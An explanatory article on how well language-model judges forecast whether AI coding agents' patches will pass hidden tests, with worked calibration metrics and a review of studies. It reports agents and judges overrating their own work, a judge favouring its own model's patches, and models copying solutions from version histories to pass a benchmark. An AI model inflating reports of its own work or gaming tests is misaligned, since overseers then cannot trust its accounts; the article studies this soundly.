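# How well language-model judges forecast whether an AI agent's work will succeed

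## What does it mean for a forecast of success to be calibrated?

A language model is a computer system that has learned to continue text. An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in many steps using tools, for example by editing files and running commands. People who give work to an agent often have to decide what to do with the result before anyone knows whether it is good. A judge can help them decide. It is a language model that looks at the work and states how likely it is to succeed. The judge's answer is a forecast, like a weather forecast, because it concerns an event that will later happen or not, and anyone who keeps a record can check it.

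Forecasts of success are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the work succeeds, so that about 80% of the work given an 80% chance succeeds. Meteorologists have measured calibration since at least 1950, and their methods apply to language models with little change. Developers of language models rarely publish such measurements. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures in any of them.

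### One task, from request to test result

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, because the outcome is easy to establish there. A typical source of tasks is *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,865 problems from 41 software projects. Each problem is built from two consecutive saved versions of a project's code between which the developers resolved an issue. The agent starts from the older version, with a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests will call. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then run on the patched code. Some of them failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check that the issue is resolved. The others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else.

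*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task, in which a search on Open Library, an online book catalogue, was supposed to return one more identifier for each book. The agent's patch added a single line, which put the identifier on the list of fields that a search fetches by default. A judge received the task description, the patch and a copy of the project with the patch applied. It could open and search files and read the version history, but it could not run the code or see the tests. The line resembled the way the code handled other identifiers, and the judge gave the patch an 85% chance of success. A second judge, told to look for faults, traced the identifier further through the program and found that a later function would drop it from the reply. This judge gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

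That failure alone does not prove the 85% wrong, since about one in seven tasks given that forecast should fail. A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, so it takes many forecasts to check whether tasks given an 85% chance of success succeed about 85% of the time.

Unlike a forecast, a verdict such as "this patch is correct" doesn't express a degree of confidence. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, describe a policy that needs one: a team accepts high-confidence code after a light review, reads the middling cases carefully and rejects the rest. A verdict also doesn't specify what would show it to be wrong, whereas a forecast names an event, here the result of the hidden tests. That result is only a proxy for correctness. Spiess and colleagues point out that tests can miss errors, contain errors of their own, or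 be "flaky", passing and failing on the same code. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add that tests from real projects are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue being fixed. A judge may therefore be right about the code but wrong about the test result, so a good forecaster of test results has to allow for bad tests.

### Whose work, and at what point

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, strongly influenced the practice of asking language models for such forecasts. It tested two kinds. The first, P(True), forecasts whether a particular answer is true. The team gave the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability that the model placed on (A) as the forecast. The second, P(IK) for "I know", forecasts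 whether the model would answer a question correctly, before any answer exists. For this forecast, the team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an additional output of the model to predict the share that were correct.

P(IK) concerns the model doing the work, whereas P(True) concerns the work itself, regardless of its source. Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to agents as P(IS), short for "I succeed". P(IS) is the probability that an agent built on a particular model completes a particular task, given the available information.

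A self-forecast is a forecast of an agent's success made by the agent itself or by another copy of the same model. The two Open Library judges were such copies. There is slight evidence that models have some inside knowledge of their own abilities. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other model's. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models state markedly more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. Results for self-forecasts should therefore be kept separate from results for forecasts about another model's work.

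The timing of the forecast changes its object as well. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write the ideal forecast at step *t* as

$$q_t = P(Y = 1 \mid H_t)$$

where *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *H_t* is everything that has happened so far. In practical terms, one would restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it finishes successfully. Before the work begins this can be a genuinely middling number, because the same agent may solve a task on some attempts and not on others. After the work, the patch is fixed and, flaky tests aside, so is its result. A forecast of 60% at that stage reflects what the judge cannot make out by reading.

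Between those points, a good forecast may rise when the agent finds something useful or fall when it makes a mistake, but a rise doesn't guarantee success. In another case from Kaddour and colleagues, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. A judge that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, reasoning that an agent might not know the exact name of the setting in the underlying Chromium software. A judge that saw the finished patch gave it 82%, but that patch also failed.

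### How to get a number out of a judge

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a percentage, but the wording needs some care. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests several prompts, including one that asks "how confident you are about your answer" and one that asks how likely that answer is to be correct, on scales of 0–1 and 0–100. In these prompts, the number measures the judge's confidence in its own verdict, so a verdict of "incorrect" with 90% confidence is a 10% forecast of success. Kaddour and colleagues avoid this conversion by asking directly for the probability that the patch is correct.

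A different method is to have the judge answer with a single word, YES or NO, and to look at the probabilities behind the word. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If *l_y* and *l_n* are the logarithms of the probabilities for YES and NO, Shum and colleagues take as their score

$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

If a model puts 0.54 on YES, 0.06 on NO and 0.40 on other tokens, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. Shum and colleagues trained their model on past agent work with known results, which makes it a verifier, while Spiess and colleagues used the probability of TRUE from models they had only prompted. Both scores differ from the probability a model assigns to code while writing it, which measures how expected the text is. Spiess and colleagues looked at thousands of single-line completions to which a model had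 given an average token probability above 90%, and found that only 52% passed their tests.

Another method is to run the judge many times and use the share of runs that end in "correct" as the forecast, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.90. This works even when a model's provider doesn't release token probabilities, but it takes 20 runs, and it measures how consistent the judge is, so a judge that wrongly answers "correct" every time produces a forecast of 1.0. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), following an earlier survey, sorts confidence measures into the same families: stated confidence, token probability and agreement across samples.

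Researchers have not settled which way of getting a probability from a model is best calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the stated confidence of chat models such as GPT-4 was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities on three sets of factual questions, often with half the calibration error. For a judge that compared answers in pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an average error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In other comparisons, token probabilities were better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer a reason for the disagreement. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of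 model and dataset, this reversed which measure had the lower calibration error. Their token score is the probability of the answer itself, not of a YES, so the result does not transfer directly to judges of code. It is still a good reason to distrust any general ranking of the methods and to check how researchers obtained each forecast.

### Calibration and discrimination

Take *N* forecasts *f_i*, each with an outcome *y_i* that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Perfect calibration means that for every probability *p* that the judge uses,

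$$P(y = 1 \mid f = p) = p$$

One invented example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose an agent has written 100 patches and 30 of them pass the hidden tests, so the base rate is 0.30. The judge gives 60 patches a 0.9 chance of passing, and 21 of them pass, a rate of 0.35. It gives the other 40 a 0.4 chance, and 9 of them pass, a rate of 0.225.

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the base rate:

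$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i$$

The mean forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and overconfidence is 0.40. Expected calibration error, or ECE, makes the comparison separately within groups of similar forecasts and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\right|$$

Here *n_k* is the number of forecasts in group *k*, and the barred terms are the group's mean forecast and its pass rate. For the judge, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.40. This equals the overconfidence figure because the judge's mean forecast is too high in both groups. If it were too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

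Subtracting 0.40 from every forecast would reduce the judge's overconfidence to zero, because its mean forecast would then equal the pass rate of 0.30. The judge would still be badly calibrated. Its forecasts would now be 0.5 and 0.0, but 9 of the patches with a forecast of 0.0 pass, and its ECE would be 0.18. The ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped, and it would be zero if all 100 were in a single group. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers seldom justify their choice of groups, and that choice varies between papers. Kim and Kang divide the scale into ten equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of forecasts into each of ten groups.

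Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to work that succeeds than to work that fails. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers write AUC. It is easiest to understand as a contest between pairs. Draw one success and one failure at random, and ask which has the higher forecast:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f^{+} > f^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f^{+} = f^{-})$$

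Pairing each of the 30 successes with each of the 70 failures gives 2,100 pairs. The judge gave the success 0.9 and the failure 0.4 in 651 pairs (21 × 31), and the reverse in 351 (9 × 39). The other 1,098 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is (651 + 549)/2,100, or about 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak discrimination, and the estimate is uncertain because there are only 30 successes. Its standard error is about 0.05, so a judge with no discrimination could have produced this record by luck.

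The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it cannot detect overconfidence. Subtracting 0.40 from every forecast, for example, leaves it at 0.57. ECE does not measure how well the forecasts separate patches that succeed from patches that fail. A forecaster that gives each of the 100 patches a 0.30 chance of success is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no patch above another.

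Most of this would not be visible from verdicts alone. If the judge had just called the first 60 patches correct and the other 40 incorrect, it would have been right about 52 of the 100. It would have been right about 70 if it had called every patch incorrect.

### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

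$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (f_i - y_i)^2$$

For the judge, the 21 passes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the 39 failures at 0.9 contribute 0.81 each, the 9 passes at 0.4 contribute 0.36 each, and the 31 failures at 0.4 contribute 0.16 each. The total is 40, which divided by the 100 forecasts gives a score of 0.40. Always forecasting 0.30, which requires no judge, scores 0.21, which is much better on this measure.

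The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that a patch has a chance *p* of passing but reports *q*. With probability *p* the penalty is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*². The expected penalty works out as

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster has no control over the last term. The first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so reporting anything other than the true belief makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. With *p* = 0.35, the expected penalty would be 0.35 + 0.30*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0, so the forecaster would do best to report that failure is certain, even though it does not believe this. ECE is not proper either, since a constant forecast of 0.30 achieves a perfect score. Although a prompted judge is not trying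 to minimize any score, propriety matters to people who compare or train judges, because a proper score gives no advantage to systematic exaggeration or hedging. Raghu and colleagues apply proper scores to the forecast at every step of an agent's run.

The same identity shows where a bad score comes from. Within a group of patches that share the forecast *f* and have a pass rate *o*, the mean squared error is (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). The first part is miscalibration and the second is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gets from there to the standard result in one further step. By the law of total variance, the average variance inside the groups equals the overall variance of the outcomes minus the variance between the group pass rates. So

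$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1 - \bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how much actual pass rates differ between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The judge's score of 0.40 is 0.194 (reliability) − 0.004 (resolution) + 0.210 (uncertainty). Nearly all of its avoidable error is miscalibration, and its resolution offsets almost none of it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score divides in this way, not only those based on squared error.

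A forecaster's predictions can have resolution and still score worse than a constant forecast. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a case with the same base rate of 0.30. Events have one of six equally common probabilities: 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 1.0 whenever the true probability is 0.55. This exaggeration adds 0.034 to the Brier score through the reliability term, while resolution subtracts only 0.029, so the forecaster scores worse than someone who says 0.30 every time.

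Because uncertainty is part of the score, Brier scores from sets of work with different base rates are not comparable. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest where it rains almost daily. If it rains on 95% of days, a permanent forecast of 95% scores below 0.05 without any skill. The usual remedy is the skill score, the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the constant base-rate forecast:

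$$\text{SS} = \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}} - \text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{BS}_{\text{ref}} = \bar y(1 - \bar y)$$

Perfect forecasts score 1 and the constant forecast scores 0. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, so small positive scores can be respectable.

Recalibration means mapping the stated probabilities to corrected ones with the help of past outcomes. In the example it would replace 0.9 with 0.35 and 0.4 with 0.225. (A fair test would then use new patches, since here the correction comes from the same outcomes that score it.)

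| Forecaster | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as it stands (0.9 and 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | −0.90 | 0.57 |
| Judge minus 0.40 (0.5 and 0.0) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.240 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Judge after recalibration (0.35 and 0.225) | 0 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Always 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |

Recalibration removes the whole reliability penalty and halves the Brier score, but the recalibrated judge is barely better than a constant forecast. Evaluating forecasts of success therefore requires checking both whether the average is right, overall and at each probability the judge states, and whether the judge can tell good work from bad. Recalibrating on past outcomes can correct the averages but cannot improve the judge's ability to tell good work from bad, because replacing 0.9 with another number does not separate the 21 patches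 in that group that pass from the 39 that fail.

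## How well do models predict whether code will pass hidden tests?

Real judges have performed much like the invented one in the worked example, whose forecasts averaged 70% when only 30% of the patches passed. Kaddour and colleagues asked OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.2-Codex to assess 100 patches it had written. Its forecasts averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed. Its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.57 in the example. Judges built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were also far too optimistic, and they ranked finished patches no better.

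### The experiment

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files, and an agent could work on each for roughly 15 minutes. Agents built on each of the three models attempted every task. Other copies of the same model then acted as judges, so the main results all concern self-forecasts.

As in the Open Library example, the judges could read the project but could not edit it or run any code. This prevented them from getting the test results, or from attempting the task themselves and basing their forecasts on their own partial solutions.

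Each judge gave a number from 0 to 100 under one of four conditions. Before the work, it had the task description and the unchanged project. During the work, it read the record of the agent's steps at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. After the work, it had the finished patch and the patched project. In the fourth condition, also after the work, the prompt told the judge to look for bugs before giving its number.

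| Agent and judge | Forecast | Mean forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35% passed) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | *Always 35%* | 35% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22% passed) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
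| | After the work | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | *Always 22%* | 22% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27% passed) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| | *Always 27%* | 27% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

The rows in italics, which are not in the paper, show the score for a constant forecast of the base rate. That forecast would beat every method that Kaddour and colleagues tested. This comparison is a little unfair, since a judge doesn't know the base rate in advance. But forecasting 50% every time requires no knowledge and always gives a Brier score of 0.25, which also beats every method, although Claude comes close with the bug-finding prompt.

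Much of the forecasts' error comes from being too high on average. Subtracting the average overconfidence from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that amount. This would lower the score of GPT's forecasts after the work from 0.40 to about 0.25, which is still worse than the constant forecast. Of the nine sets of forecasts in the table, only GPT's forecasts before the work would clearly beat the constant forecast after this correction, scoring about 0.21 against 0.23.

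Gemini is the extreme case. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easier and harder tasks. Most of its forecasts after the work were still close to 100%. Its Brier score was 0.65, the same as the expected score for picking 77 of the 100 patches at random, rating them certain to pass, and rating the other 23 certain to fail.

Kaddour and colleagues also stress that forecasts were too high for failing patches more often than they were too low for passing ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for passing patches were below 30%. A judge that gave high numbers to everything would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the models are especially bad at recognizing failure. The distributions of forecasts for passing and failing patches overlap almost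 completely, so the asymmetry probably adds little to what the averages already show.

### Can the judges tell good patches from bad?

The AUROC figures run from 0.51 to 0.64, but they are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Kaddour and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping (redrawing the sample many times and recalculating the result), which gave 95% intervals about 0.25 wide. The interval for GPT's forecasts after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the judge could be slightly worse than guessing or good enough to be useful. Of the seven intervals in the paper, only the one for Claude with the bug-finding prompt (0.51 to 0.76) lies entirely above 0.5. The interval for GPT's forecasts before the work has a lower end of 0.50.

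Surprisingly, all three models discriminated slightly better before they saw a patch than after. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues call the consistency across models suggestive, but it is weak evidence. If there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier forecast one time in eight, and these comparisons are not independent because they use the same 100 tasks. In the preprint, Kaddour and colleagues accordingly claim only a tendency, but in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they state without qualification that the earlier forecasts discriminate better.

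The forecast for the qutebrowser task rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, which shows how seeing a patch could make a forecast worse. The second judge listed the patch's contents, such as a new value for the setting and a check on the software version, and said the logic seemed sound. It did not mention the first judge's main worry, that the agent would not know the setting's exact name. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts a judge from the task's difficulty, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

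### Confidence during the work

On average, the judges' forecasts fell considerably as they watched an agent work. Between the first checkpoint and the last, GPT's mean forecast fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

This fall in confidence was almost useless as a warning, because it was about as large in successful runs as in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues found no significant relation between the fall and the outcome for GPT or Gemini. They describe Claude as a partial exception, with a weak but significant correlation, but Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points on average) than in failed ones (38 points). Stopping the runs in which it fell most would therefore have stopped slightly more of the successful ones.

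Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last, while Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52 and GPT's stayed near 0.53. With samples of this size, all three patterns may be noise.

Two of the models also had their lowest calibration errors in the study at these checkpoints. GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the last checkpoint and Claude's was 0.19 halfway through, both lower than with the bug-finding prompt, which the paper presents as the best calibrated method. The AUROCs at those checkpoints were 0.53 and 0.52. The forecasts had moved closer to the base rate but were no better at distinguishing the runs that would succeed from those that would fail.

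### Asking the judge to find bugs

The ordinary prompt asks whether the patch is correct. The bug-finding prompt tells the judge that its job is to find problems, including edge cases and gaps. The judge explores the surrounding code and reports any flaws before giving a number. Judging with the bug-finding prompt took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary prompt.

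The extra work helped in the Open Library task, where only the bug-finding judge noticed the function that would drop the new field. But the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will find the problem. Another failed patch, from a different task, added a missing method to an interface. The forecast for it was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% after it. The bug-finding judge noted only minor concerns and gave it 85%.

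Averaged over all tasks, the prompt lowered the forecasts and therefore the calibration error. The share of failing patches that received a forecast of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. The prompt may have led the judge to find real faults, in which case its forecasts should fall more for patches that fail than for patches that pass. Or it may have lowered the forecasts for all patches alike, which also improves calibration when most patches fail.

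Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the prompt to search for bugs lowered forecasts for passing and failing patches. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so the prompt only lowered its forecasts across the board. Gemini's fell by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Gemini and Claude may have learned something from the search, and their AUROCs rose by 0.06 and 0.09, but neither result is significant (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

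For GPT, the team also compared the prompt with Platt scaling, a form of recalibration that passes each forecast *f* through an S-shaped curve:

$$g(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(af + b)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to make the corrected forecasts match known outcomes as closely as possible. The correction reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. But the paper does not mention a separate set of patches for the fitting, so the 0.01 was probably measured on the same 100 patches used to fit *a* and *b*.

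In that case a very low ECE is almost guaranteed. The fit makes the average corrected forecast nearly equal to the pass rate, and because GPT's forecasts hardly separate good patches from bad, the corrected values all lie near 35%. The low ECE is therefore weak evidence of how the correction would perform on new work. The equal drops and the lack of improvement in AUROC still support the conclusion that the prompt added no information for GPT.

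Combining forecasts helped less than the prompt did. Taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work reduced GPT's ECE to 0.32 and Claude's to 0.31. This is unsurprising, because when most patches fail, the lower forecast is usually closer to the truth. Taking the higher forecast produced the best AUROC in the study, 0.68 for GPT, but raised GPT's overconfidence to 44 points. The same method gave an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these combinations, and the best result from several methods tested on 100 tasks probably overstates how well the method works.

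Agreement between different models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini nearly always forecast success, so almost all of the shared predictions were of success. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

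### Do the judges favour their own model's patches?

Each judge assessed patches from its own model, so favouritism might explain the high numbers. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's work on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a mean forecast of 74% and Gemini's 51%, a significant difference, which the paper calls self-preference. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

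GPT may appear to prefer its own work simply because its patches are better, or look better. Both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT's patches did pass more often over the full set of tasks (35% against 22%). Either way, favouritism cannot account for the overconfidence, since Gemini was more optimistic about GPT's patches than about its own. The check did not include Claude.

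### Are the tests to blame?

Kaddour and colleagues asked for the probability that a patch was correct but scored the forecasts by whether the patch passed the hidden tests. The forecasts would also look too high if those tests rejected correct patches.

The tests in SWE-Bench Pro are often wrong. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, as a replacement for an older one with similar faults. It withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed all 286 and judged 249 (34.1%) to be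 broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

Some of these tests check for details that the task description never mentions, and some task descriptions are incomplete or misleading, so a correct patch can fail. To estimate how much of the overconfidence this could explain, one can assume that the tests for every broken task reject correct patches. If the agents solved broken tasks as often as the others, GPT's 35 passes would have come from 70 sound tasks, and its true success rate would be 50%. The most extreme assumption is that the agents solved every broken task.

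| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| True success, if agents did equally well on broken tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Highest possible success, with 30% of tasks broken | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Highest possible success, with 34.1% of tasks broken | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

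GPT and Gemini are overconfident even under the extreme assumption. Claude's gap shrinks to four points at OpenAI's estimate of 30% and disappears at the engineers' figure, so bad tests could in principle explain it. But Claude would then have solved all 34 of the broken tasks and only 27 of the other 66, which is hard to believe. If it solved the same share of both groups, its forecasts were still 22 points too high.

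Other broken tests let wrong patches pass. OpenAI's engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 random tasks, lists overly lenient tests as a leading complaint. In one example, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but neither test checked this because both supplied an email address. The audit also found a task whose tests require a wrong answer, because the developers had implemented "is not one of" as "is one of" and fixed the mistake only later. Claude did much of the audit's analysis, so the counts deserve some caution. Where tests are too lenient, fewer patches are correct than the pass rate suggests, so the judges are more overconfident about correctness than the table shows.

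Bad tests also make a judge look worse at ranking. If a share α of the recorded failures are really successes, and these are typical of all successes, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{recorded}} - 0.5 = (1 - \alpha)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Under the extreme assumption, with 30% of tasks broken, α is 30/65 for GPT, and its AUROC of 0.58 after the work would correspond to a true value of about 0.65. Claude's would rise from 0.55 to 0.58 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.52. Faulty tests may therefore hide some of GPT's ability, but even with this correction, none of these models would be a good judge of finished patches.

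The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study could also read version histories. If those histories contained the official fixes, the judges could have compared each patch with the correct solution, but their AUROCs were too low to suggest that they did.

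### Judges of short programs

Agents' patches are long and depend on code spread over a whole project. Language models seem, on the whole, to be better at judging short, self-contained programs, at least when they only have to rank them. One benchmark of this kind is CodeJudgeBench, which *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes and builds on. CodeJudgeBench measured how often each of 26 judges chose the good answer from a pair of answers to the same problem, one good and one bad. The pairs covered three tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing tests.

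Accuracy on such pairs resembles an AUROC, since both measure the chance of ranking a success above a failure. Judging pairs is easier, however, because both answers address the same problem and the judge only has to pick the better one. In their own experiments, Zhao and colleagues found high accuracy, especially for code repair, but it depended heavily on the prompt. Given the same answers, a GPT-based judge chose the better set of tests 77% of the time under a neutral prompt and 63% when the prompt contained a distracting remark.

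Pairwise choices contain no information about calibration. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring it in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* by asking for absolute scores. They started with programs that passed their tests and had a language model alter them according to fixed rules. Some rules introduced bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a missing condition for ending a recursion, while others changed only the style or structure. They ran tests to confirm whether each program still worked. This produced 1,962 programs, scored from 0 to 5, where 5 means ready for use, 3 or 4 means working but in need of tidying, and 2 or less means broken.

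Judges ranked these programs reasonably well, but their scores were systematically too low, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite. Several differences could explain this. The scale mixes correctness with style, so a judge that takes off many points for style will look pessimistic even if it is right about every bug. The faults also came from a list of rules, whereas an agent's faults are those that remain after it has tried to get the code right. Wang and colleagues' experiment does not separate these possibilities. It does show that language models are not always optimistic when they judge code, and that a correction worked out on one kind of work may be wrong for another.

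### Newer models

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest available. A search found no study that compared stated probabilities with hidden-test results for models released after early 2026. The closest results come from two other kinds of study.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which agents had to recreate a program from scratch, given its compiled version and documentation. Each agent then scored its own work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared that score with the percentage of hidden tests the work passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their scores had little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, sometimes above 90 when it had passed fewer than half of the tests.

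Claude Opus 5, on the other hand, usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. This doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge, because it seems to have given itself about the same average score as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and overrated itself by 20 points, which implies an average self-score of around 85. Opus 5 passed 97% and underrated itself by a little over 10 points, which also implies around 85. An agent that always gives itself the same high score will overrate itself when it does badly and underrate itself when it does well. On one task, Opus 5 and Sol passed only 7% and 14.5% of the tests, but both gave themselves about 70. The comparison is loose because the agents were asked only how well they had done, with no mention of tests.

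The second kind of study uses verdicts instead of probabilities. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two of the paper's authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool for such reviews. Every patch had passed the tests of the older SWE-bench Verified collection, but stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels marked 55 as wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

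For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects. This gives 0.58 for the weakest combination and 0.74 for the best, Opus 5.5 at high effort. The best figure is well above anything in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, even though the sample contained no patches that fail ordinary tests, which are presumably easier to catch. But these reviewers could run code, and Opus 5.5 had evidently seen many of the official fixes before. For 38 of 67 issues, given only the issue text, it could reproduce every changed line of the fix that the text did not already contain. For both reasons, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement.

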